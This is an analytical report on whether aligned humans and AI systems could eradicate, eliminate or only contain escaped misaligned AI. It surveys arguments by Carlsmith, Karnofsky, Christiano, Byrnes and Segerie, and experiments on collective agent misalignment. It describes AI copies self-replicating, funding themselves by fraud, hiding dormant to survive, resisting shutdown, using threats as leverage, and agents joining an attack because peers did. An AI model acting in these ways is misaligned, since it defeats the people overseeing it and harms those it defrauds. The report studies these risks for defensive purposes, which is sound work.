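# Whether aligned actors would eliminate misaligned AI or only contain it

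## The question and the possible outcomes

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. Most research on misalignment is about preventing it, by training systems to have the intended aims, or about keeping faulty systems from doing harm. A smaller, more scattered literature deals with what happens after prevention fails, when misaligned systems are running on computers that nobody can simply switch off and people are trying to remove them using AI systems that work as intended. The defenders might eliminate the misaligned systems, contain them year after year while continuing to spend money and suffer damage, or lose to them.

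Suppose a company finds copies of one of its AI systems running on machines it does not own. A few of the machines belong to businesses that don't know the copies are there. Others belong to enthusiasts who like having the system and ignore requests to delete it, and some machines nobody can locate. The copies commit fraud to pay for their computing. The company shuts off everything in its own data centres, but the copies elsewhere keep running. Governments order hosting firms to search their servers, rival AI companies use their own systems to look for traces, and over six months the number of known copies falls from several thousand to about forty. What happens to those forty, and to any copies nobody knows about?

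A misaligned AI need not be malicious. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026) compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own) with the genies of folklore, who grant wishes literally. An agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the phrase "going rogue" risky, because in one recent case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Whether an agent is following instructions also matters for removal, because a system that follows a bad instruction may stop when someone corrects it, while a system with aims of its own may have reason to keep running.

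A copy is "at large" when it runs on computers that neither the developer nor any authority can simply switch off. A misbehaving copy in the developer's own data centre is not at large as long as someone there can cut its power. Escape is hard to reverse because a trained model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it and run it on any suitable hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that stopping people from running a released model could become effectively impossible if the model fits on an unmonitored computing cluster. If only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might step in before the weights spread further, but checking that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

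The aligned actors are the humans, institutions and AI systems working to stop misaligned AI, though they may compete or disagree about everything else. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects their AI systems to include narrow, specialised tools as well as more general systems that behave as intended in at least some settings. The AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, imagined several responsible companies using their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. It may be uncertain, however, who counts as aligned. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims could behave well for a long time after release because an open bid for power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. Some of the aligned actors' own systems might be misaligned in this way.

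### When the question arises

This report sets aside two related questions. The first is whether a developer can confine a model to a test environment. If it can, no copies get out and there is nothing to remove. Engineers often call this confinement "containment", but here the word refers only to an outcome in the wider world. The second is whether an AI system could take over before anyone resists. If one did, there would be no contest to analyse.

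In the remaining, middle case, copies are at large, defenders know about them and can still act, and neither side wins immediately. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing and stopping an AI system's unintended bid for power. He gives an easy case, in which a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and a hard one, in which a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The contest over elimination begins with the hard case. Its course depends on the system's capability and the strength of the opposition, and Carlsmith warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable". The question would be trivial if the system were arbitrarily capable, or if any competent administrator could quickly remove it.

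How close the world is to such a contest keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence from that February, reported that the ability to keep operating despite shutdown attempts had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. Current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and they lost track of longer tasks. That assessment predates the incidents of summer 2026. Fortune reported that in some of them, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations.

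### The disease-control scale

Public health officials have argued for decades about what it means to get rid of something that spreads, and they have terms for different degrees of it. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) describes five levels that specialists agreed on at a 1997 workshop. These levels can be applied to AI with some adjustment.

| Level | For a disease | Dowdle's example | For misaligned AI |
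|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate effort holds illness or deaths at a locally acceptable level; the effort must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Containment: misaligned AI persists at large, but its numbers and the harm it does stay below a ceiling |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the illness in a defined area; the effort must continue | Neonatal tetanus | Copies persist at large but do no harm |
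| Elimination of infections | No infections with the agent in a defined area; the effort must continue | Measles, polio | Elimination: no misaligned AI is running at large, but defenders must keep working to prevent its return |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently; the effort can stop | Smallpox | Eradication: elimination everywhere and for good, so that the defensive effort can stop |
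| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No copy of the weights exists, even in the developer's archive |

The second row matters because the number of copies of an AI system and the damage they do are separate measurements, and a limit on one does not guarantee a limit on the other. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil, so newborns can stop dying of tetanus while the bacterium remains widespread. Something similar could happen with AI. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that some systems able to copy themselves and adapt to shutdown attempts might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

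The last two rows differ in what may remain in storage. A model's weights in a guarded archive are like a laboratory's stock of a virus, in that they don't spread unless someone steals or releases them. A copy on a disk that the defenders can't find is a bigger problem, because it makes the disk a reservoir, a place where copies survive out of the defenders' reach and can spread again. If nothing is running at large, elimination holds, but the defenders can't safely disband while such a disk might exist. Because checking for further copies is so hard, defenders could achieve eradication without ever knowing enough to declare it.

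The scale also leaves open how low "control" has to be. The Carter Center, an American charity active in disease eradication, has published definitions that include control to a level at which a disease is no longer "a public health problem", and they describe that level as arbitrary. For leprosy, it is fewer than one case per 10,000 people. A working group, in a proposal published by the CDC, the US public health agency, wanted every claim of control to include a number. The group also wanted to replace the term "elimination" with "regional eradication", with countermeasures ending once there is no more risk of importing the disease. That idea suits islands better than computer networks, because a country that has cleared its own data centres of misaligned AI remains within reach of copies running abroad.

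Dowdle also gives three main indicators of whether a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test that detects infections able to spread, and no other host or environment in which the agent can sustain itself. For AI, the defenders would need a way to stop copies from spreading, a way to find them, and no reservoirs where they could persist. A reservoir doesn't rule out eradication, however, if the available tools can reach it. Dowdle also stresses that new tools can make an ineradicable disease eradicable, so today's difficulty in tracking model weights is not necessarily permanent.

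### Five outcomes

In the example of the forty copies, the best outcome is eradication, which means the defenders remove every copy and the search teams can stop looking.

Elimination with permanent vigilance looks the same to the public as elimination without it. No copies are running, but the monitoring never ends, because a hidden file or a new escape could start the trouble again. Vigilance could require more than paid staff. The newsletter essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* raises the worry that societies would have to keep building and empowering ever stronger AI systems indefinitely, in case a rogue one is hiding somewhere.

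Under containment with continuing damage, the forty copies become sixty, then thirty, then fifty. They keep stealing and disrupting, and the defenders remove them about as fast as they multiply. Karnofsky's essay *Success without dignity* describes a similar world, in which some misaligned systems are at large but aligned ones far outnumber them, and the aligned majority uses its numbers to push for standards and monitoring that suppress the rest. He concedes that heavily outnumbered misaligned systems might still cause a catastrophe. Being rare relative to aligned AI also doesn't limit how many misaligned systems there are. If the total number of AI systems grows a hundredfold and the misaligned share stays the same, the misaligned population grows a hundredfold too.

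Negotiated coexistence limits a misaligned AI by agreement, whereas containment limits it by constant removal. Carlsmith suggests that coexistence might come about if a system had made so many back-up copies that humans could destroy them all only by some extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet, or if it controlled weapons that would make further conflict ruinous. The two sides would then settle, perhaps by confining the system to some domain. He thinks matters would already be dire by that point, and he doubts that the arrangement would last, because a system with long-term aims would still have reasons to gain power and would now have a permanent place from which to do it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled,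 highly capable AI is unlikely to share those incentives. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the systems that worry Carlsmith make plans using models of the world and could presumably weigh a threat quite well. A stronger reason for doubt is that a system with copies in unknown places offers no obvious target for retaliation, so the threat may be empty, and it is hard to see what else would enforce a bargain.

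The fifth outcome is resurgence ending in takeover. Resurgence occurs when a contained or nearly eliminated population grows past the limit that held it. Defenders may still beat the population back down. Resurgence becomes takeover when humans permanently lose the power to decide their own future, whether to one AI system or, as Carlsmith adds, to many that compete with one another.

Eradication and takeover are final by definition. Containment, elimination and coexistence can each turn into another outcome, so a forecast of any of them needs a time span, such as two years or a century.

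### One lineage, or misaligned AI as a class

A lineage is one AI system together with all its copies and modified descendants, so the forty copies in the example belong to a single lineage. Misaligned AI as a class includes every misaligned lineage, even those that future training runs have yet to produce. Infectious disease persists even though smallpox has been eradicated. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that centuries of effort have eradicated, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites this as a sign of how hardy evolution makes such nuisances. AI could easily follow the same pattern, with defenders removing each lineage completely while new ones keep arriving through new training, theft or release. The arrival of new misaligned systems after earlier ones are removed is called reintroduction.

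Defenders could eliminate every lineage of rogue AI while rogue AI as a class persists. Suppose that, over a decade, four new lineages escape each year and defenders need an average of three months to remove every copy of each one. No lineage lasts, but on average one is at large at any given moment (four a year times a quarter of a year each). Two writers could agree on these facts and still describe the decade differently, one reporting that humanity wipes out rogue AI every time and the other that rogue AI has become a permanent feature of life.

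Real texts also shift between the two. Carlsmith is discussing a lineage when he calls a widely copied system "quite difficult to eradicate", but he has moved to the class when he later writes that people must correct the problem and also prevent it "from re-arising". Removing a lineage requires finding and deleting its copies. A defender could do that very well and still make no progress on keeping the class down, which requires dealing with what produced the lineage. Carlsmith names as causes the technical difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use risky systems anyway, and the number of actors able to take that risk.

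Eradicating a lineage is therefore a plausible aim, but eradicating the class is a much stranger one. For the latter, defenders would have to reach a state in which nobody ever again builds a misaligned system that gets loose, and in which preventing this takes no continuing effort.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No contest between aligned actors and misaligned AI has reached an outcome, so there is no record of how often defenders win. The available evidence is about parts of the problem or about similar problems.

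Some of the evidence is argument from each side's likely resources and incentives, which can expose hidden assumptions but can't measure anything. Mathematical models make the assumptions explicit. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, for instance, treats the suppression of AI failures as a selection process in which influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour. A model can show which quantities determine the outcome, but someone still has to supply their values. Campaigns against diseases, pests, malicious software, insurgents and terrorist groups provide cases whose outcomes are known. Tabletop exercises that simulate an AI emergency can show how officials and experts might decide under pressure, but the organisers choose how capable the imaginary AI is. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve actual AI systems, but they mostly lasted hours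 or days and seldom involved determined opposition.

Historical cases such as contamination and disease are imperfect comparisons for misaligned AI because they don't involve an opponent that plans. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to avoid the clean-up. Evolution can defeat a drug or a pesticide, but a virus can't study the plans of the people working against it. Even so, the disease record doesn't set an upper limit on the defenders' chances against AI. Misaligned AI needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which people make and could in principle ration, whereas many pathogens need only a host or standing water. Insurgents and people who write malicious software do plan, so they are closer comparisons in that respect, although an insurgent can't copy himself.

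## Arguments over whether aligned actors would prevail

Karnofsky makes an optimistic case in *Success without dignity*, arguing that humanity has a decent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if hardly anyone works on the problem and nobody makes a surprising breakthrough. By a decent chance he means one above about 10%. He is therefore disputing that doom is nearly certain, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that the defenders win.

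### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky starts from the premise that AI systems of roughly human ability might take little effort to align. A model that has learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing probably has some concept of doing what its supervisor hopes it will do, and a little further training might be enough to tie its behaviour to that concept. Developers could also add simple checks, such as training watchdog systems to argue that other systems are dangerous or searching hard for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Karnofsky grants that alignment could also turn out to be "fiendishly hard". His premise is weaker now than when he wrote, because he was encouraged by how little reinforcement learning (training by reward) the leading models had then received. Developers have since moved towards rewarding the results of long tasks, as he guessed they would, and he thinks this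 creates more chances to teach deception by accident.

If aligning AI systems takes few extra resources, aligned systems should come to outnumber misaligned ones by a wide margin. This assumes that developers are willing to spend those resources and can tell whether the resulting systems are aligned, since systems that behave well only under observation could otherwise be counted as aligned.

An aligned majority of AI systems could do more alignment research, threat analysis and standards enforcement than human staff ever could. Karnofsky suggests they might find a cheap alignment method that also works for stronger systems, or help produce a demonstration of danger alarming enough that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also become good enough at finding and fixing security holes to contain even extremely capable opponents. He thinks any of these could make misaligned AI rare,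 and the majority's advantage could then reinforce itself.

Comparing the numbers of aligned and misaligned systems is most informative when the systems are about equally capable. Karnofsky leans, without much confidence, towards the view that AI-driven research would mainly make each system stronger rather than mainly multiply systems of human level. In that case, one misaligned system from the newest generation could matter more than a thousand aligned systems from the generation before. The same AI labour can also go into building more capable AI instead of defending against it.

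Even if every premise holds, some misaligned AI would remain. It would be rare, but as Karnofsky concedes, it might still cause a catastrophe.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. His reasons are that attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may be short of resources, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI with the powers that defence requires.

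Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or more resilient societies would fix this. He thinks some drastic measures could work: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't submit to human correction, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry these out.

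Karnofsky replies in a footnote that Byrnes seems to assume there are fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction that only draconian plans could stop. He sees little historical evidence of this, since the rare capable people who wanted widespread destruction, even if it harmed them too, have so far failed to cause it. He has yet to hear of a specific vulnerability that persuades him otherwise. He adds that a relatively small number of surviving humans might be enough to stop misaligned systems if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He also expects misaligned systems to do less damage when the odds are against them, and he suspects that Byrnes overestimates the cost of alignment.

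The historical point is the strongest, but the record may be good partly because so few people have tried. A system that can copy itself could make many attempts. The remark about survivors applies only to takeover, because a world in which a remnant of humanity defeats the machines has still suffered a catastrophe. A system in a hopeless position might also still act. If it expects to be deleted, it has little to lose from a long-shot attack, and if its aims are small, such as stealing enough money to keep running, it can achieve them without defeating anyone.

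The two writers disagree about the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort an attack takes compared with stopping it. Pessimists usually emphasise that defenders must guard many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told her that it needed to be lucky only once, while she would "have to be lucky always". But the defender can also have the advantage. The security blogger Richard Bejtlich wrote in 2009 of an "intruder's dilemma", in which someone who has broken into a network must hide every trace because the defender needs to notice only one. If each action carries an independent 1% chance of discovery, defenders have about a 95% chance of noticing an operation of 300 actions.

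Aligned actors may have the advantage against some actions of a misaligned AI but not others, because it can strike, grow or hide. Defenders have few chances to detect a single destructive act beforehand. They have many chances to detect growth, since the copies have to keep acquiring computers and money, but almost none to detect a dormant copy. Defenders could therefore stop a misaligned population from expanding without being able to find and remove its dormant copies. The population would then be contained but not eliminated, and this could last even if the defenders won every open fight.

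### The single domain theorem

A 2025 forum post on AI offence and defence presents the attacker's advantage as a "single domain theorem". In the Swiss cheese model of safety, several imperfect layers of protection together stop what each would miss alone. According to the theorem, this model breaks down if the attacker can win in even one domain where victory is sufficient for takeover. The post's candidate domains include hacking, manipulating people and creating new technology.

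The theorem proves nothing beyond its premise. Let S be the set of domains in which winning is sufficient to take over the world. The theorem states that an attacker who wins in a domain in S takes over the world, which is true by the definition of S and would be true even if S were empty.

A substantive claim would be that S has members and that misaligned AI could win in one of them. The post offers some considerations but does not demonstrate this. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, though it calls its ratings speculative, and suggests that the ability to make an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough for takeover. Killing a great many people is different from gaining control, and an AI that depends on human-run power stations might lose its power supply if the pathogen killed the people who run them.

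The theorem also blurs the difference between layers and routes. An attacker must get through every layer on a route, but needs only one route to succeed. Suppose a route to takeover has four layers and each independently stops 80% of attempts. The chance of getting through is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With ten such routes and one attempt on each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is still only about 1.6%. Adding an eleventh route with a single layer raises that chance to over 20%. This shows why defenders should worry most about their least protected route, but it gives no reason to think that layers fail where they exist. However, the independence assumption overstates the defenders' chances, because an opponent that plans will look for a flaw that all four layers share.

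Even the post's own example of a single-domain victory has several steps. An AI escapes from training, persuades a person to copy it to a system connected to a weapon, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again. Defenders could interrupt that sequence at any point. In a longer invented scenario in the same post, a logistics AI passes its alignment tests and spreads hidden copies, but network monitors catch it and operators isolate it. The story is not evidence that events would go this way, but it describes a case in which one layer of defense fails and the defenders are still well short of losing the domain.

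A theorem about elimination would be as circular as one about takeover. It would assume that a misaligned AI has one safe reservoir, which is enough to keep its lineage going, and conclude that the AI survives. But this assumption is much weaker than the one needed for takeover, because the AI would have to avoid discovery somewhere but wouldn't have to defeat anyone.

### Copying the minority's strategy

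In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a misaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each group has as many resources as the AI. If every group can also acquire influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should have 99% of the total. Christiano takes this reasoning from a piece by Jessica Taylor on coalitions in games.

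The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much. "Stealing" here only means imitating. If the misaligned AI makes money by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owners. Christiano also requires the influence to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

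When most AI systems are aligned, Christiano's argument is reassuring about takeover but rather discouraging about elimination. If all hundred groups play equally well, the aligned 99% keep their share, but so does the misaligned 1%, which gets richer in a growing economy. To shrink that 1%, the majority has to stop imitating the minority and act against it. Christiano thinks it could, and remarks near the end that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", but he doesn't develop this point, on which elimination would depend.

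Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one he considers most important is that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it, in which case they would have no aligned AI to copy the strategy with. Several others arise because the two sides have different things to lose. An AI that doesn't care about living things could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on, and humans couldn't make an equivalent threat. He allows that the asymmetry might instead favor humans, since machines rely on complex infrastructure. A minority might also threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of it, and the majority can't copy that tactic.

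The AI could also gain influence by spending a larger fraction of its resources on it than humans do. If the AI starts with 1% of all resources and devotes everything to long-run influence, while humans devote a tenth of theirs, then 1 unit competes against 9.9, and the AI's share of influence rises to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time gain that the majority might recover, for example by taxing savers.

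Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he had broader preferences in mind, such as gaining influence that the owner can use later, and that the AI would know as much as its misaligned rivals about which resources are useful. His answer assumes that the owner trusts the AI a good deal, because the owner would be approving plans that only the AI can evaluate.

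Rohin Shah, another commenter, accepted that people would probably keep 99% of resources if they had solved alignment, already controlled that much and weren't fighting among themselves. He was unsure how the world would get there, because he usually worries about scenarios in which nobody has solved alignment and misaligned systems acquire most of the resources. On the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and Byrnes gave 20%. The group was small and self-selected, so its answers can't settle the matter, but few members treated the assumption as a safe default.

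The AI researcher David Krueger discusses Christiano's assumption in his newsletter essay on whether a single rogue AI could destroy humanity. He thinks the answer depends critically on what the rogue AI would face. If it faced only humans, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could wait for its chance and turn people against one another. Other AI systems would improve humanity's odds, but only if they were clever enough and had enough freedom to act. Krueger suspects that humans who insist on AIs that carry out simple, predictable orders might lose to an opponent that makes its own decisions at superhuman speed. He also objects that Christiano's picture seems to require a perfectly aligned AI that faces no risk of its own creations going rogue.

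### Law and trust

The law limits what defenders can do. As the 2025 forum post points out, an aligned AI works for people or organisations that must obey the law, so it is not allowed to break into a stranger's server to delete a hostile copy, even though a misaligned AI can break into the same server to install one.

How much a defensive AI could do would depend on whom it worked for. A security company's system could protect its clients' machines but would have few legal options elsewhere. A police system would have wider powers, but only within the country's territory and after someone had broken a law. An army's system could operate abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but normally could not act against the country's own citizens. A secret service's system might be able to do more if its actions remained undiscovered.

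Owners can also obstruct the removal of an AI. A company whose AI has escaped will presumably agree to its removal, but the enthusiasts in the earlier example won't. According to the post, perhaps only the police could act without an owner's consent, and only against an AI that was breaking the law. An owner might even want the AI to take over, believing it would run the world better.

Working within the law has benefits too. Defenders can raise money openly, hire staff and ask the authorities for help, and a court order can get them into a data centre that an outlaw could enter only by deception or hacking. Legislatures can also give them new powers. According to the post, this would probably not be easy, since looser rules for defensive AI could endanger people and the public might resist them.

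Legal limits probably hinder the elimination of misaligned AI more than they help it take over, because the measures needed to remove it become harder to justify as it becomes rarer. A large and destructive population of misaligned AI would give governments strong reason to declare an emergency. Forty inconspicuous copies would not, but finding them might require searching private computers on a scale that voters would refuse to accept.

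The defenders could decide to drop the limits. One drastic measure Byrnes considers is relying on friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, meaning that they don't accept correction or shutdown by humans. Such a system could respond quickly and wouldn't have to repeat its supervisors' mistakes, which would partly answer Wei Dai's objection. But if the designers had got its aims slightly wrong, they would have given a misaligned AI authority over other people's computers, with no way to shut it down. People therefore have good reason not to trust an AI that much, even though withholding that trust slows the defence.

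### Whether the aligned side would stay aligned

All these arguments depend on the aligned side staying aligned, including when thousands of its systems work together. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues that developers can't take this for granted, because systems that are each aligned on their own can form a group that isn't. He draws on several experiments with groups of AI agents.

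De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents on the same language model. At each step they picked an agent at random, told it what the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted the formula ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]), where m is the first opinion's lead over the second, running from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. "Aligned" here means only that agents follow the position the model favours by default.

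A group can settle wherever m = tanh[β(m + h)]. When conformity (β) is weak, the group can settle only on the side the model favours. When conformity is strong and the model's leaning (h) is slight, the equation has a stable solution on each side, and a group that starts on the other side can stay there. If β is 2, for example, a group can be trapped this way when the leaning is weaker than about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions. Such traps could form for 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. On some questions no trap appeared. For example, agents running on Gemma, a smaller Google model, always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few of them supported it at the start.

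The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later withdrew them. In one case, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50, which stayed tipped after they were withdrawn. In another, 225 had no lasting effect. If something similar happened among defensive AI systems, removing the original misaligned copies wouldn't restore the systems they had influenced. But De Marzo and colleagues speak of "small numbers" of adversaries, and 35 against 50 is not a small number. A misaligned minority of 1% would be unlikely to tip the majority this way unless the majority was already close to its tipping point.

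Newer models don't necessarily hold their positions more firmly. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments in which ten agents were given opposing stances to defend. Groups running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, stayed divided, while agents running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their stances under peer pressure. Giving up an assigned opinion is very different from giving up a value, though, and may even be sensible in a debate.

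Experiments on what agents produce are more relevant to defence. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal, which a grader scored from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the main model tested, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, although the teams did better on the business goals. Single agents also refused the work more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. On a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

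The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents that worked on one narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Karnofsky's majority has to restrain its deviant members, but in these teams the members who objected lost their influence. Simple review steps didn't close the gap. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, and claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist. A team searching for rogue copies might face less temptation, though it could still have targets to meet and rules that slow it down.

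Peer behaviour also seems to have mattered outside such experiments. Großmann quotes an agent from the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as one reason.

Großmann acknowledges that the group experiments use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore can't show that aligned systems become misaligned by interacting, but they do show that current safety training doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will behave well. Defenders in the near future would be using systems trained in much the same way.

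A small failure rate among aligned systems would matter a great deal because there would be so many of them. With 99 aligned systems for every misaligned one, the number of misaligned systems would nearly double if 1% of the aligned ones became misaligned. Most of these would still be running on hardware that their operators control, but some might be the systems that defenders had assigned to look for escaped copies.

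## Arguments over whether a losing AI would survive

If the aligned side stays aligned and wins, its systems would far outnumber the misaligned ones, and any misaligned copy that came into the open would lose the fight. A few copies may still be running somewhere, and whether they survive depends partly on how many resources the defenders will devote to finding them.

Carlsmith usually assumes that humans won't let an AI keep any power it gained by misbehaving. One exception is an AI with so many back-up copies that deleting them all would take something as extreme as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer.

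Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading, but a copy on a disk in somebody's basement would still be there when the network came back. Destroying every computer would eliminate the AI, but it would also wreck hospitals, power grids and payment systems. Nobody would order that to get rid of forty copies that commit fraud, though somebody might consider it if the forty seemed likely to become forty million. How much damage is worth accepting therefore depends on what the surviving copies could later do.

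Carlsmith's doubts about a lasting compromise apply to an AI that has long-term aims and real opportunities to gain power. Not every misaligned system has such aims, and the opportunities may be poor. Carlsmith points out that research and manufacturing need infrastructure that is hard to hide, that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that a system that was expensive to train may be even more expensive to improve. He also imagines a system that training has stopped from behaving in the worst ways, such as directly harming people, but that still seeks power in other ways. A surviving AI could therefore want power and have chances to pursue it for decades without succeeding, though defenders would still have to keep watching it.

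### The debate over self-replicating AI

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, makes the best-known case that a self-replicating AI would persist. Autonomous replication means that an AI copies itself to new computers and pays for them without human help. Adaptation means that it changes in response to obstacles, including attempts to shut it down. Segerie's argument depends mainly on whether a copy can cover its own costs. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and a copy reliably earns more than that, it can save the difference to pay for a second copy, and the population grows exponentially. He expects the growth to level off eventually, leaving an AI that is always present, "like an endemic virus that is hard to shut down".

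Segerie thinks removing every copy would do far too much harm, since the AI could spread again from any one place where it survived. He says shutting down the internet would gradually starve cities, because the world's logistics depend on it, and someone could start the model again afterwards. But he thinks society could probably stop early versions that can't adapt well if they caused enough disruption.

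A commenter on his post suggested an economic reason why the numbers might level off. Ordinary companies would run similar agents for profit and spend the proceeds on more computing. Their competition would lower the price of AI services and raise the price of computing until the two were nearly equal. A rogue copy, with the same expenses and the added need to hide, would then run at a loss. In a 2026 discussion elsewhere, another commenter made a similar argument about model quality. Someone with sole access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could have made a fortune with it in 2011, but a business built on it today would lose its customers to rivals with better models.

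This argument is strongest against copies that earn money legally, since copies that steal can survive without a profit margin. One sceptic of Segerie's position conceded that crime by rogue AIs would be hard to prevent, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. Others doubted this, including one who had just rented three servers, each with eight high-end AI chips, without any identity check.

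The same sceptic argued more broadly that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society, constantly fending off people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and the more copies they put to work, the easier they would be to detect. The sceptic allowed that a superintelligence could manage all this. With systems of roughly human ability, the sceptic worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned systems that people would be deploying on purpose, some of them to do AI research.

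Another participant accepted much of this but still thought that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. Many untracked chips are already in circulation, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate insurgent groups. But the participant expected the world to shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply. The AIs' position would then get worse as manufacturers and governments controlled newer and better chips more carefully.

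Suppose rogue copies hold 10,000 chips, can't get any more and lose 10% of them each year to breakdowns and raids. After seven years they have about 4,800. If the world's total computing power has doubled every year, their share of it has fallen more than 250-fold. But they could still run about thirty instances of a very large model if each needs 160 chips, the figure assumed in one rough calculation in the debate. Better software might also make those instances more capable than the ones they started with.

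The squeeze therefore weakens the survivors relative to everyone else, but not necessarily in absolute terms. Relative weakness makes it harder for them to compete for customers, attack well-maintained networks or take over. It protects less against an act such as designing a pathogen, which might require only a certain level of skill, though better vaccines and monitoring could raise that level.

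The squeeze also depends on the aligned side continuing to advance. One participant worried that governments might slow AI development because of misalignment while rogue systems kept advancing and caught up. This participant guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The sceptic replied that a world capable of coordinating a slowdown could also slow the rogue systems. That would probably help, but companies have employees, which makes them easier to track than software that works without any, so a slowdown that restrained every company might still miss some rogue AIs.

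Rogue AIs will probably need human industry for some time. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. Until an AI reaches that point, it relies on the same suppliers as the society hunting it, so the defenders can't cut off its chips and electricity everywhere without cutting off their own.

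All this assumes that copies of the AI escape and survive the first response. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could not yet make a rogue deployment withstand a high-priority shutdown effort. However, it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

### Hard to remove but not necessarily dangerous

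The participant who doubted that anyone could fully shut down rogue AIs said this did not imply that they would obtain even 5% of the world's chips, that they could take over or do significant damage, or that self-replication should be the main worry. An AI could survive for years because nobody thought it was worth removing.

Segerie gives a 60% probability that an AI able to replicate, hide and resist shutdown would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control, though he doesn't expect the first self-replicating systems to kill everyone. He bases this on natural selection. Copies that are better at surviving and gaining resources leave more descendants, so a population that nobody can remove should become more capable and more self-preserving. He expects this to push it towards takeover eventually.

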